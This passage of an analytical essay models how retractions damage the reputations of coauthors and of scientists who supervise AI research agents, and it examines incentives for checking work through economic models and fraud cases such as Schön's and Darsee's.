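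The retractions also differed in how informative they were. Jin and colleagues excluded authors with more than one retraction, which removed many of the worst frauds. Azoulay and colleagues kept such authors. Bayes' rule, the source of the earlier formula, shows why this matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers think an eminent scientist is 95% likely to be reliable and an ordinary one 50% likely. If unreliable scientists have a certain kind of retraction four times as often as reliable ones, a retraction of that kind lowers those beliefs to 83% and 20%, so the eminent scientist loses 12 points and the ordinary one 30. If unreliable scientists have it a hundred times as often, as might be true of fabricated data, the beliefs fall to 16% and 1%, so the eminent scientist loses 79 points and the ordinary one 49. Alessandro Bonatti, one of Azoulay's colleagues, also attributes the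 eminent scientists' larger fall to their higher starting reputation in MIT News' *How retractions hurt scientists’ credibility*.

Jin and colleagues also suggest, as an explanation, that the guilty person in the other study was typically obvious. That seems only partly right. Azoulay and colleagues found just 24 of their 376 faculty members unambiguously to blame, all in misconduct cases. Most of the people blamed were students, postdoctoral researchers or technicians, whom the study didn't cover. So readers often knew that somebody had cheated but had no clear reason to blame the professor, and the professors lost citations anyway. The 24 may account for part of the 17.4%, since the researchers didn't estimate their losses separately. Even so, a reputation probably protects a supervisor much less against a subordinate's fraud than against a subordinate's mistake. Mongeon and Larivière's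 finding that last authors lost nearly half their output after somebody else's fraud is consistent with this.

Readers may be overreacting to misconduct by eminent scientists. Misconduct accounts for 38% of retractions among eminent scientists and 42% among the rest, so the cause of a retraction is a weak guide to who is reliable. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that publicity may explain the reaction, because far more people hear about a fraud involving a famous scientist. A supervisor's exposure to blame may therefore depend partly on how newsworthy the failure is.

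### A model of shared blame

Jin and colleagues explain their results with a model of two coauthors. Each is again either reliable or unreliable. A reliable author's contribution is false with probability $q_G$ and an unreliable author's with a higher probability $q_B$. One false contribution is enough to make the whole paper false, so if the two authors' errors are independent,

$$\Pr(\text{false}) = 1 - (1 - q_1)(1 - q_2)$$

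where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two authors' error rates.

Readers learn that the paper is false but not whose contribution was at fault. Let $p$ be the probability they gave, before the retraction, to the first author being reliable. Let $F_G$ be the chance that the paper is false if that author is reliable, and $F_B$ the chance if not. The earlier formula then gives their belief after the retraction, with $F_G$ and $F_B$ in place of $\lambda_G$ and $\lambda_B$.

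The partner's error rate enters both $F_G$ and $F_B$. If readers aren't sure how reliable the partner is, they use an average of $q_G$ and $q_B$, weighted by how likely they think each one is. The more often the partner errs, the closer $F_G$ and $F_B$ are, and the less readers learn about the first author from a false paper. If the partner always errs, both equal 1 and readers' belief about the first author doesn't change.

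Jin and colleagues prove four results:

1. A false paper never improves an author's reputation.
2. The proportional loss shrinks to nothing as readers' trust in the author approaches certainty.
3. The better the partner's reputation, the more the author loses.
4. The partner's reputation stops mattering as readers' trust in the author approaches certainty.

The third and least obvious result is that an author's loss grows, or at least doesn't shrink, when the partner's reputation improves. This loss increases with the ratio $F_B/F_G$. Write $a$ for the chance of a false paper when both authors are unreliable, $b$ when one is, and $c$ when neither is. When the partner's reputation improves, the change in the ratio has the same sign as $b^2 - ac$, which simplifies to $(q_B - q_G)^2$ and so can't be negative.

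Blame can be divided unequally, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose that reliable scientists err in 1% of their papers and unreliable ones in 10%. Readers think a professor is 95% likely to be reliable and a student 50% likely. After the two publish a false paper together, readers lower these estimates to 89% for the professor and 18% for the student. If the student had written the paper with another student whom readers trusted equally, they would have lowered their estimate for each student only to 30%.

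### An AI agent as the partner

The same invented error rates can be applied to a supervising scientist whom readers think 95% likely to be reliable. If the supervisor writes a false paper alone, the belief falls to

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.10} \approx 66\%$$

If the supervisor's partner is an equally trusted human, readers expect that partner to err in 1.45% of cases (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%). The chance of a false paper is about 2.4% if the supervisor is reliable and 11.3% if not. If the paper turns out to be false, readers' belief that the supervisor is reliable falls from 95% to 80%.

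Finally, replace the human partner with an AI agent that readers know to err 30% of the time. The chance of a false paper is $1 - 0.99 \times 0.70$, or 30.7%, with a reliable supervisor and $1 - 0.90 \times 0.70$, or 37%, with an unreliable one. The belief becomes

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.307}{0.95 \times 0.307 + 0.05 \times 0.37} \approx 94\%$$

The supervisor loses one percentage point of trust when a paper produced with the agent proves false, compared with 29 when the supervisor worked alone. The paper was likely to be false no matter who supervised the agent, so readers learn almost nothing about the supervisor from it.

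In this model, this protection weakens as agents improve, so supervisors have more to fear from each false paper. The belief falls to 89% with an agent that errs 5% of the time and to 78% with one that errs 1% of the time.

### The supervisor as an inspector

The model fits two people who each contribute a part of the paper. It fits less well when an agent does all the research and the supervisor only decides whether the result is good enough to publish. In that case the paper is false only if the agent makes an error and the supervisor misses it. Jin and colleagues don't consider this case, but it needs only one change to their model. If $e$ is the agent's error rate and $m$ is the share of errors that the supervisor misses,

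$$\Pr(\text{false}) = e \times m$$

Suppose that a reliable inspector misses 10% of errors and an unreliable one 80%. After a false paper, the belief that the supervisor is reliable falls from 95% to

$$\frac{0.95 \times e \times 0.10}{0.95 \times e \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times e \times 0.80} = \frac{0.095}{0.135} \approx 70\%$$

Because the agent's error rate cancels out, the supervisor loses 25 points however often the agent errs, so blaming a bad agent is no defence. A bad agent is more dangerous to an inspector because it produces more errors to miss. Even a reliable inspector would let through false papers 3% of the time if the agent erred 30% of the time, compared with 0.5% if it erred 5% of the time.

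The result depends on readers believing that a careful inspector would have caught the error. If reliable inspectors miss 70% of errors and unreliable ones miss 80%, readers' confidence that the supervisor is reliable falls only to 94%, about the same as when they treat the agent as a partner. Arguing that nobody could have spotted the error can therefore protect a supervisor even when blaming the AI can't.

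Real supervisors often act as both partner and inspector. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) describes a project in which an agent did most of the work on a piece of scientific software, while a physicist made all the decisive judgments. The physicist acted as a partner in redesigning the program's architecture and as an inspector in rejecting a calibration patch. The paper argues that intellectual responsibility should stay with the human for now, and that such software should come with a log of the supervision. Readers could then see which parts the human had shaped and which the human had only approved.

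Formal guidance treats the supervisor more like an inspector. ICMJE tells authors to review what AI produces, and *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes standards that would specify which human must verify each AI contribution. If a published paper names the person who verified the statistics and they turn out to be wrong, that person will struggle to blame the agent. But such guidance can't determine whom readers blame.

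### Whom people blame when AI is involved

The most direct evidence comes from banking. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,801 participants, about a two-member team that had made a mistake in handling loans. The team was either two humans or a human and an AI system, and participants had no information about which member was at fault. They divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more responsibility for the human the researchers were asking about.

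People consistently held the human more responsible when the partner was an AI. In the first experiment, participants imagined themselves on a team that had discriminated against loan applicants. They assigned themselves 48 points of responsibility when their partner was an AI and 41 when it was a colleague. In the second experiment, participants judged another employee, who received about 65 points with an AI partner and 51 to 54 with a colleague. It made little difference whether the team had falsified clients' finances or mixed up file numbers. The human received more responsibility partly because participants thought the AI had less freedom to act on its own. This accounted for a little under half of the difference in the second experiment.

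These results fit the inspector view better. A human who could have questioned or overruled the machine gets more of the blame, even when nobody knows who made the mistake. But the results don't refute the partner model, which predicts that a partner escapes blame only when readers consider the other partner, human or machine, less reliable. Nyilasy and colleagues gave no error rates, and participants in the first experiment rated the two kinds of team about equally good, so they may not have thought the AI was worse than a colleague. The participants were also members of the public judging a bank. And a scale that splits responsibility between two parties can't measure how much trust the human lost.

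Other experiments suggest that an AI can take blame away from people. In one scenario from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI tells a human to make money, and the human independently decides to hack banks. In another, the roles are reversed. Participants put more blame on whichever of the two did the hacking. By that standard, an agent that chose its own flawed analysis after receiving a short brief would take more of the blame than the scientist who wrote the brief. The comparison is loose, because hacking a bank is a deliberate crime and the human in the scenario doesn't sign off on the result. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports research in which people who saw an AI as more human-like blamed it more and the humans involved less. Calling a system an "AI scientist" might therefore reduce the blame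 its supervisor receives.

No study appears to have measured how much scientists' trust in a supervisor falls after an agent-produced paper turns out to be false, though the experiment wouldn't be hard to run. In *Judgments of research co-created by generative AI*, Niszczota and Conway (2023) asked 402 people about a researcher who delegated parts of a project to either a PhD student or a language model, including how far they would trust that researcher to oversee future projects. The same question could be put to working scientists about a researcher whose paper a journal had retracted, with the agent's error rate high in some versions and low in others. If the supervisor lost less trust when the agent was known to be bad, respondents would be treating the agent as a partner, whereas if the error rate made no difference, they would be treating the supervisor as an inspector.

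## When a penalty makes checking worthwhile

A penalty gives people a reason to check a paper only if the loss they avoid by checking outweighs the time it takes. On plausible numbers, it usually doesn't. The risk of retraction justifies roughly an hour of checking per paper, while a thorough check might take 20 hours. AI agents widen the gap, because a scientist could use those 20 hours to produce more papers. Partners who are liable for each other may monitor each other, but only if they can easily see each other's work and stop it when something is wrong. A scientist who supervises an agent alone can't leave the checking to a colleague, but this encourages checking only if the penalty is large enough to matter.

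### The checking condition

Take a scientist who cares only about the penalty. Let $e$ be the chance that a paper has a serious flaw, $d$ the chance that a check finds it, $r$ the chance that a flaw left in the paper becomes public, and $L$ the loss if it does. A check that costs $c$ is worth doing if

$$c < e \times d \times r \times L$$

The product $r \times L$ is the scientist's exposure. Suppose, to invent a case, that 20% of papers have a serious flaw and a 20-hour check finds 60% of these flaws. Of the flaws that remain, 2% become public, and each of those costs the author the equivalent of 500 hours of work. On average the check saves

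$$0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.02 \times 500 = 1.2 \text{ hours}$$

so it costs almost 17 times what it saves. The table shows how far each factor would have to move, with the others unchanged, for the check to break even.

| Factor | In the example | Needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious flaw | 20% | Impossible (over 100%) |
| Chance that the check finds it | 60% | Impossible (over 100%) |
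| Chance that an unfound flaw becomes public | 2% | 33% |
| Loss if it does | 500 hours | About 8,300 hours |
| Cost of the check | 20 hours | 1.2 hours |

Even if every paper had a serious flaw and the check caught every one, it would save only 10 hours. For the check to be worthwhile, the loss would have to reach about four and a half years of full-time work. Even last authors caught up in somebody else's fraud typically lost only about a year and a half more output than controls over five years. Fraud is also much rarer than the flaws in the example.

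The 2% is probably too high. The share of all papers whose flaws become public is $e \times r$, or 40 in 10,000 here, but journals have retracted only about 12 in 10,000 of the papers published in 2021. At that rate the check saves about 22 minutes, and calculating this doesn't require knowing how many papers are flawed. Flaws can also become public through corrections, failed replications and critical comments, though these presumably harm the author less than a retraction.

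A quick check can still be worthwhile. If half an hour spent rerunning the code and looking up the references catches 30% of serious flaws, it saves 0.6 hours. So the penalty can motivate a scientist to do only the first and easiest part of the checking.

The condition also leaves out the work of dealing with a flaw once it is found. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who hands a task to an AI system and decides how carefully to check the result. A worker who finds an error has to do the task again, which reduces the gain from finding it. In the example above, an author loses 10 hours on average by leaving a flaw in the paper. If repairing the flaw would take longer than that, or if the paper would have to be abandoned, an author who cared only about the penalty would be better off not knowing. Most scientists also want to be right, and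 they don't want to build their next project on a false result. These motives may explain more of their checking than the penalty does.

### What changes when papers are cheap

If a paper takes 500 hours to produce by hand, a 20-hour check uses the time needed for 4% of another paper. If the supervisor of an agent spends only 10 hours on each paper, the same check uses the time needed for two. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, assumes that authors get a fixed benefit from every paper, even one nobody reads, for example because hiring committees count publications. They get a further benefit if other people use the paper. In this model, halving the effort of writing a paper doubles the number an author writes. The fixed benefit might shrink if committees stopped rewarding numbers, but until then an hour of checking means giving up more credit than it did when papers were written by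 hand.

People may hand work to an AI even when it is worse at the work than they are. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A worker who is bad at spotting errors will still delegate the whole task and check nothing if the effort of doing it by hand outweighs a tenth of the difference in value between success and failure. Workers in the model delegate either everything or nothing, so a slight difference in ability can determine whether someone does all the work or none of it.

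Software companies already face this problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a report that agents at the payments company Stripe propose more than 1,300 code changes a week, which people then review. Reading a change properly, running the tests and comparing the result with the task takes far more work than clicking "approve".

Scientific output has grown less dramatically so far. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites an estimate that scientists produced 24% to 89% more manuscripts after they began using language models, depending on their field and background. In a survey of scientists who said AI saved them time, 46% reported spending more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

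The growing number of papers also affects the chance that a flaw becomes public, because readers and referees have no more time than before. According to Achim, submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025. In data from a major submission system, people accepted 43% of invitations to review in 2018 and 22% in 2024.

In Kuhle's model, readers ignore, verify or trust a paper depending on how likely its author's papers are to be correct. Suppose that using a false result does twice as much harm as using a true one does good, and that the time needed to verify a paper is worth a fifth as much as a true result. Readers then verify papers by authors whose work is between 20% and 90% likely to be correct. They ignore authors below that range and trust those above it. As the number of papers grows, readers' time becomes more valuable. Once the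 time needed to verify a paper is worth half as much as a true result, readers verify only authors between 50% and 75%. An author whose papers are 80% likely to be correct is then trusted instead of verified, and so has less to fear from a hidden flaw.

This weakens the argument from penalties, because established scientists, who have the most standing to lose, become the least likely to be penalized. Lacetera and Zirulia (2011), in *The economics of scientific misconduct*, reach a similar result about fraud in a model without AI, where star scientists are more likely to cheat than average ones and less likely to be caught. The lack of scrutiny can also change what researchers try to do. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) models researchers who divide their effort between work that would survive a careful check and work that merely looks good. If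 checks are rare enough and looking good is rewarded enough, they put all their effort into work that merely looks good.

Better agents don't solve the incentive problem. If only 2% of papers had a serious flaw, the loss needed to justify the 20-hour check would rise to about 83,000 hours, more than a 40-year career. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School similarly conclude that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, as Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains. People also tend to miss rare errors, so the check may get worse.

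Each paper would have fewer flaws to find, but there may still be more flawed papers in total. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while AI triples the number of applications, so harmful approvals rise by half.

A supervisor who publishes more papers is more likely to face a scandal. With the original numbers, each unchecked paper has a 0.4% chance of a public flaw, so the chance of at least one in five years is about 6% for someone who publishes three papers a year and 70% for someone who publishes 60. This higher risk justifies checks that cover many papers at once, but it doesn't make spending 20 hours on any single paper more worthwhile unless each new scandal does more damage than the last. For example, if 20 hours spent testing the agent on problems with known answers prevented a fifth of the serious flaws in a year's 60 papers, it would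 save 24 hours. So a penalty would most likely lead a prolific supervisor to do some testing of the agent but read very little of the papers.

### Leaving the check to a coauthor

Coauthors may fail to check even when the penalty is large enough to make checking worthwhile. Suppose a check takes 20 hours and saves every coauthor 40, and a second check would find nothing new. A sole author would check every paper. Each of several coauthors would check if nobody else were going to, but would rather somebody else did it. If they don't coordinate, the balanced outcome is for each to check just often enough that the others are indifferent between checking and not checking. With two coauthors, each checks half the time, and 25% of papers go unchecked. With six, each checks 13% of the time, and 44% go unchecked.

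This is a version of the free-rider problem that Holmstrom (1982) analysed for joint work in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. If five people share the proceeds of a project equally, each gets only a fifth of the value of any extra effort. Holmstrom's solution is an outsider who can make the team's total reward differ from what it produced, for instance by withholding everyone's pay when the result falls short. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, shows that this generally doesn't work perfectly if the team members dislike risk.

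A retraction partly resembles Holmstrom's solution, because all the authors can lose at once and one author's loss doesn't reduce another's. But his solution relies on an outsider who can see how well the team has done, and most flaws in papers stay hidden. Eminent coauthors also tend to lose less than the rest of the team.

### Penalties that checking cannot avoid

A penalty encourages checking only if people who check can expect to lose less than people who don't. The earlier collaborators that Hussinger and Pellens studied had no chance to inspect the fraudulent work. They would have lost the same citations however careful they were with their own papers, and they could have protected themselves only by working with different people.

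Choosing partners carefully does some good. In *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents*, Varian (1989) models a bank that interviews one member of a group of borrowers and then lends either to all of them or to none. Good borrowers have an incentive to keep bad ones out, because a bad one might be picked for the interview. But a bad borrower can offer to share the loan money with the others in return for a place in the group. In the simplest version of the model, the good borrowers refuse only if a good project more than doubles the money invested.

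In science, the safest collaborator is usually someone with a long, clean record. Scientists who fear guilt by association may therefore avoid newcomers and trust established colleagues without checking their data. Choosing a reliable partner works better for a supervisor of AI, because a more reliable agent produces fewer flaws in every paper and choosing it doesn't shut newcomers out of a career. The remaining flaws still go unchecked, however.

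Hussinger and Pellens argue that penalties for association also discourage scientists from exposing a colleague's misconduct if others will regard them as complicit. They cite a survey in which whistleblowers fared worse during the investigation than accused scientists who were later cleared, although both groups reported limited long-term effects.

Fear of a penalty might make a coauthor check before publication, but it can also make them hide a flaw they find afterwards. In the first example, a coauthor who finds a flaw after publication has an expected loss of 10 hours if they say nothing, and a loss of 500 hours if they report it and receive the full penalty. The record of self-reported errors suggests that an honest mistake may be safe to admit, but reporting a colleague's fraud is riskier.

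### When joint liability works

The best case for shared blame comes from small loans in poor villages. The Grameen Bank in Bangladesh lent to groups of about five people who were responsible for each other's debts. Members could not get new loans until the group had repaid the old ones. In *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, Stiglitz (1990) reports a default rate of about 2%, compared with 60% to 70% for some other lenders. He attributes this to neighbours being able to see whether a borrower was using the money sensibly, which the bank could not do cheaply.

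In Stiglitz's model, a neighbour cosigns a loan and pays part of it if the borrower defaults. The neighbour takes on risk, but the bank can offer better terms because both now have a reason to choose safe projects. When the liability is small, the better terms outweigh the added risk.

The result depends on conditions that many research teams don't meet. Neighbours learn about each other with almost no effort because they live close together. They can also stop a risky project by reporting it to the bank, which then takes control of it. The groups are also small. Stiglitz warns that in a large group, each member would prefer that somebody else did the monitoring and put up with the resentment that follows a report. Two biologists who share a laboratory bench come fairly close to these conditions, but a clinician and a statistician in different countries don't, because neither can easily judge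 the other's work.

Later evidence raises doubts about whether joint liability made the lending groups succeed. Gine and Karlan (2014), in *Group versus individual liability*, ran two randomized trials in the Philippines. One removed joint liability from existing groups, and the other assigned villages to joint or individual liability from the start. They did not find more defaults without joint liability in either trial. The groups still met every week, so regular contact may have been enough to keep people repaying. The paper also reports larger memberships after three years in the groups that lost joint liability.

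Dömötör, Maniadis and Tsakas (2024), in *Optimal Culpability in Research Teams*, apply the idea to science. A junior scientist may commit fraud, and the penalty for getting caught is too weak to prevent it. A senior coauthor can leave the project, go ahead without checking, or run a check that may give the wrong answer. More accurate checks require more resources.

If only the cheat is liable, the senior scientist never checks and the junior always cheats. Making the senior liable for fraud they knew about doesn't change this, because a senior who never checks won't know about the fraud. The senior has a reason to check only if they are liable regardless of what they knew and the penalty is large enough that they would rather leave a fraudulent project than take part in it.

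Suppose, using invented values, that a fraudulent project harms the senior scientist as much as an honest one benefits them, by 0.4 on the model's scale, and that cheating benefits the junior 50% more than honesty does. In the equilibrium that Dömötör and colleagues consider most useful, the junior cheats 30% of the time and the senior checks 40% of projects, with 90% accuracy. About 22% of the finished projects are fraudulent, compared with all of them when the senior isn't liable. There is always another equilibrium in which the senior distrusts the junior and declines to collaborate, so no research gets done.

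Raising the senior's penalty further reduces the junior's cheating. The senior then checks less often, though more accurately. Hussinger and Pellens note that in Lacetera and Zirulia's model, harsher punishment may deter authors from fraud but also reduce outsiders' incentive to look for it.

### One supervisor and one agent

A sole supervisor avoids the free-rider problem among coauthors, but this helps only if the penalty is large enough to make checking worthwhile. If a check takes 20 hours and the penalty makes it worth 40, the supervisor always does it, whereas a team of six would leave 44% of papers unchecked. If the penalty makes it worth only 1.2 hours, the supervisor skips it, just as a team would.

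The supervisor can also act on bad news more easily than a human coauthor can, because rejecting an agent's paper doesn't offend a colleague or damage a student's career. Stiglitz's other condition, that observation take little effort, is harder to meet. An agent can record every step, but a person still has to spend time reading and understanding the record.

A supervisor may also leave the checking to journal referees, or to a second AI system that audits the first. The audit can be useful, but *Flow-by-Flow* argues that a person accountable for the result must also verify the audit, so the work eventually returns to a human with limited time. If several people sign an agent-produced paper, each may assume that whoever ran the agent has checked it.

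The model by Dömötör and colleagues can be adapted to this situation by replacing the junior scientist, who cheats less when a check is likely, with an agent that produces the same share of flawed papers whether or not anyone checks them. Checking can then catch errors but not deter them. If the supervisor loses as much from a flawed paper as they gain from a sound one, again 0.4 on the model's scale, checking is worthwhile when between 30% and 70% of the agent's papers are flawed. Below 30% the supervisor publishes without checking, and above 70% they stop using the agent. If the loss is only an eighth of the gain, checking isn't worthwhile until about 87% of the papers are flawed.

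## Whether people check colleagues' work when they share the blame

A scientist who shares the blame for a paper has some reason to check it, even if the penalty seldom justifies much work. The retraction studies can't show whether scientists do check, because they record only what coauthors lost after a retraction.

There is little direct evidence, and it is rather discouraging. In a survey of psychologists, a second person had checked the written results of only 55% of papers, and those papers had no fewer statistical errors than the rest. In three well-known scandals, the data received the closest scrutiny after someone had raised concerns. Teams whose members share tasks have fewer retractions, but no study appears to have shown that fear of blame makes them share tasks. The best evidence that personal exposure to blame changes behaviour comes from a rule for British auditors, but studies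 of a similar American rule have conflicting results.

### How often a second person looks

Veldkamp, Nuijten and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science*, surveyed authors about 697 empirical articles that six leading psychology journals had published in 2012. They asked who had done what in each article's first or only study. At least one author replied for 346 articles. Since 99% of the articles had more than one author, a second person was almost always available to check the work.

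| Task | Articles in which at least two people took part |
|---|---|
| Running the statistical analysis | 39.7% |
| Writing down the details of the sample | 23.3% |
| Writing up the results | 26.6% |
| Checking the results in the manuscript | 54.9% |
| Having access to the data at submission | 79.0% |
| Having access to the data at the time of the survey | 41.9% |

A second person had the data for 79% of articles, but a second person checked the results for only 55%. In at least 24% of articles, then, a second person could have checked the results against the data but didn't. Lack of access explains only part of the lack of checking.

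The true rate of checking is probably lower than 55%. Veldkamp and colleagues admit that respondents may have overstated their diligence, and that "checking the results" might not have involved recalculating anything. A coauthor who read the results section and found it plausible could honestly have reported checking it.

### Whether a second person reduces errors

The same study tested whether shared work was more accurate. Psychology papers usually report a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. They also report the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, so anyone can recalculate the p-value. One published article reported a p-value below 0.03 when the correct value was 0.47.

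Veldkamp and colleagues used the program statcheck to recalculate 8,105 p-values from 430 of the articles. About one in ten was inconsistent with the numbers printed next to it. At least one inconsistent p-value appeared in 63% of the articles, and 20% contained one so far off that it might have changed whether the result was statistically significant.

The researchers preregistered the prediction that articles with shared work would have fewer errors. They could compare the survey answers with the p-values for 210 articles, and found no significant difference for any of the six tasks. A summary of Veldkamp's 2017 doctoral thesis, IOPS's *Coosje Veldkamp*, also reports no support for the idea that a second analyst reduces these errors.

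Checking may still be useful despite this result. Difficult analyses may both produce more errors and lead authors to ask for help, which would hide any benefit of checking. The sample was smaller than the researchers had planned, and authors whose articles had more errors were somewhat less likely to reply. The survey also counted a task as shared if two people were involved, even if each ran half of the tests and neither looked at the other's half.

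The result is mainly evidence that casual checking is unreliable. Recalculating the p-values would have exposed most of these errors within minutes, and since so many survived, few of the reported checks probably included a recalculation. The result is weaker evidence about how people respond to penalties, because the authors had almost nothing to fear from a wrong p-value. A fifth of the articles contained a potentially important error of this kind, while journals retract roughly one paper in a thousand.

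Evidence from retractions is more favourable to shared work. *Pathogenic organization in science* (Walsh, Lee and Tang, 2019) compared 195 retracted papers with 349 similar unretracted ones. Retraction was more common when teams had divided their labour more sharply, even after the researchers accounted for team size. In a blog post about the study, Lee and Walsh explained that a paper was more likely to be retracted when a larger share of its tasks had been done by only one person.

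Lee and Walsh think each member of such a team may assume somebody else has checked, which is the free-rider problem again. They also describe how the uncertainties in a result get lost as it passes from the person who prepared the samples to the person who ran the test to the statistician. Trust between colleagues makes people reluctant to ask awkward questions, and all three problems can arise even when everyone is honest.

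But fraud could produce the same pattern, because a person who fabricates data has a reason to keep colleagues away from it. Lee and Walsh give the example of James Hunton, an accounting professor who was the only source of the data for his studies. He gave his coauthors summaries and said that confidentiality agreements prevented him from telling them which firms were involved. In a case like this, the person divides the work that way to hide the fraud. Making teams share tasks might still expose such a person, but we can't infer from the correlation how many retractions it would prevent.

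Some work is also hard for coauthors to check because it falls outside their expertise. The biologist David Baltimore, who coauthored a disputed immunology paper, explained that a colleague had supplied the expertise in serology "that I lacked". Even if Baltimore had asked for the data, he might not have been able to interpret it.

### Close colleagues and duplicated images

*Testing Hypotheses on Risk Factors for Scientific Misconduct via Matched-Control Analysis* (Fanelli, Costas and colleagues, 2018) tested whether colleagues keep each other honest. If they do, misconduct should be rarer in large teams, where more people can object, and in teams whose members work close together. Three of the researchers had already inspected 8,138 papers from the journal *PLoS ONE* by eye for duplicated images, such as one picture presented as the result of two experiments, and had found problems in 346.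 The team compared these 346 with papers from the same journal and period that had no visible duplications.

Unlike a sample of retractions, this one doesn't depend on somebody happening to notice a flaw, because the researchers had looked at every paper.

Some image duplications were simple repeats, most likely mistakes. In others, the image had been shifted, rotated or altered, which suggests intent. For this second group, Fanelli and colleagues report that among teams spread over similar distances, larger ones had a lower risk of duplication. The evidence is indirect because it depends on how team size and international spread combine in a statistical model, and in the same model, larger team size by itself is associated with a higher risk.

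The finding was also much weaker in a follow-up. Fanelli, Schleicher and colleagues (2022), in *Do individual and institutional predictors of misconduct vary by country?*, compared 293 of the papers with 586 others whose first authors worked in the same countries. The effects of team size and international spread were weak and not statistically significant. Large international teams seemed safer in China and South Korea but riskier elsewhere. The researchers suggest that teams elsewhere may take on risk when they include coauthors from countries where manipulation is more common. If so, the risk depends more on who the coauthors are than on how many there are.

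Almost none of the characteristics in the 2018 study made a difference for simple duplications. *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage* (Fanelli, Costas and Larivière, 2015) found a similar split. Academic culture and misconduct policies were associated with retractions, which are mostly for misconduct, but most of the factors were unrelated to corrections of honest errors.

Taken with the psychology survey, this suggests that if colleagues make research more reliable, they do so more by discouraging fraud than by catching mistakes. Someone tempted to alter an image may hold back because a colleague could open the original file, even if the colleague never does. An honest mistake stays in the paper unless somebody checks. An AI agent's mistakes are like honest ones in this respect, so a supervisor who could check the work but doesn't would achieve very little.

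### What coauthors could see in three scandals

Individual cases can show what coauthors were able to see, which the statistics leave out. John Darsee, a medical researcher at Emory and Harvard, admitted to a fraud in 1981 and turned out to have fabricated much of the data behind more than 100 publications. In *The integrity of the scientific literature*, Stewart and Feder (1987) examined these publications to see how careful Darsee's 47 coauthors, the referees and the editors had been.

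Stewart and Feder found errors and inconsistencies in papers by Darsee's coauthors, as well as failures to obtain relevant data and honorary authorship (naming people as authors who have not earned it). They also found more serious lapses, such as misleading statements and unacknowledged sources of data. According to The Scientist, Stewart and Feder worked from public records, so the coauthors could have found at least some of these problems by reading their own papers closely, without suspecting fraud or visiting the laboratory.

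Some of the coauthors responded to the threat of blame by trying to stop the criticism. Stewart and Feder finished their study in 1983. The Christian Science Monitor's *Critics fault flaws in some scientific research studies* reports that several journals refused it and that threats of libel suits from some coauthors delayed its publication in *Nature* by three years.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether Darsee's coauthors were unusually careless. Stewart and Feder suspected that such lapses were common and recommended examining a random sample of papers to find out.

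Jan Hendrik Schön's coauthors had less evidence to check. Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported spectacular results around 2000, including organic materials that worked as superconductors and lasers. In *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002) examined 24 allegations about 25 papers with 20 coauthors, and found misconduct in 16 of the allegations. With minor exceptions, Schön had made the devices, measured them and processed the data alone. No coauthor had witnessed any of the most significant results. Schön had deleted almost all the raw data, and no working devices remained.

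The coauthors could still have compared the figures. According to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002), the misconduct came to light when physicists inside and outside Bell Labs noticed that figures in different papers looked suspiciously alike. In a paper on superconductivity in a plastic, one of the four curves was another multiplied by 3.96, except at a single point. The investigators confirmed this using plotting data in an early draft. A coauthor could have done the same before publication by asking for the numbers behind the figure.

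Bertram Batlogg, the senior coauthor, asked Schön for more data and experimental details, and later accepted that this had not been enough. Schön did a crucial step on a machine at his old university in Konstanz, Germany, and some physicists found it hard to understand why Batlogg never went to watch. Another coauthor, Christian Kloc, made the crystals for the experiments. He had seen Schön taking measurements, but he supplied crystals to groups around the world and said he couldn't be present every time one of them used his material.

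Beasley and colleagues cleared all the coauthors of misconduct. They found it much harder to decide what responsibilities the coauthors had to their readers, because physicists had no accepted standard. They judged each person by expertise, seniority and part in the work, and rejected the view that every author is responsible for the whole paper. They concluded that the coauthors had mostly met their responsibilities. The committee left only Batlogg's case open and, according to Physics Today, wondered whether he should have insisted on exceptional proof for such extraordinary results.

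This is a sensible way to judge people, but it gives them little reason to check. Coauthors avoid formal blame if they do what is normal in their field, so if colleagues normally trust each other's measurements, coauthors can do the same. They may still have lost standing with other physicists. Batlogg said he would check more strictly in future, and Bell Labs began requiring scientists to archive computer records and post manuscripts internally for comment. Both responses came after the scandal, and Batlogg's promise to check is weaker evidence than a record of checking would be.

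The most organized effort by coauthors to check a colleague's work concerned Francesca Gino, a Harvard Business School professor who studied dishonesty. In June 2023, after an 18-month investigation found that she had committed research misconduct, Harvard put her on leave and asked journals to retract four of her articles over concerns about data tampering. She denied wrongdoing and sued. A court case later made the investigating panel's findings public (Poets&Quants, 2024).

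Six of Gino's coauthors then launched the Many Co-Authors project in November 2023. In *About 'Many Co-Authors'*, Bazerman, Minson and colleagues explain that they listed 138 papers and contacted all 143 coauthors. For each study, they asked whether Gino had been involved in collecting the data. If she had, or if the coauthor didn't know, they asked whether the coauthor had ever had access to the raw data and whether the coauthor now had what was needed to reproduce the results.

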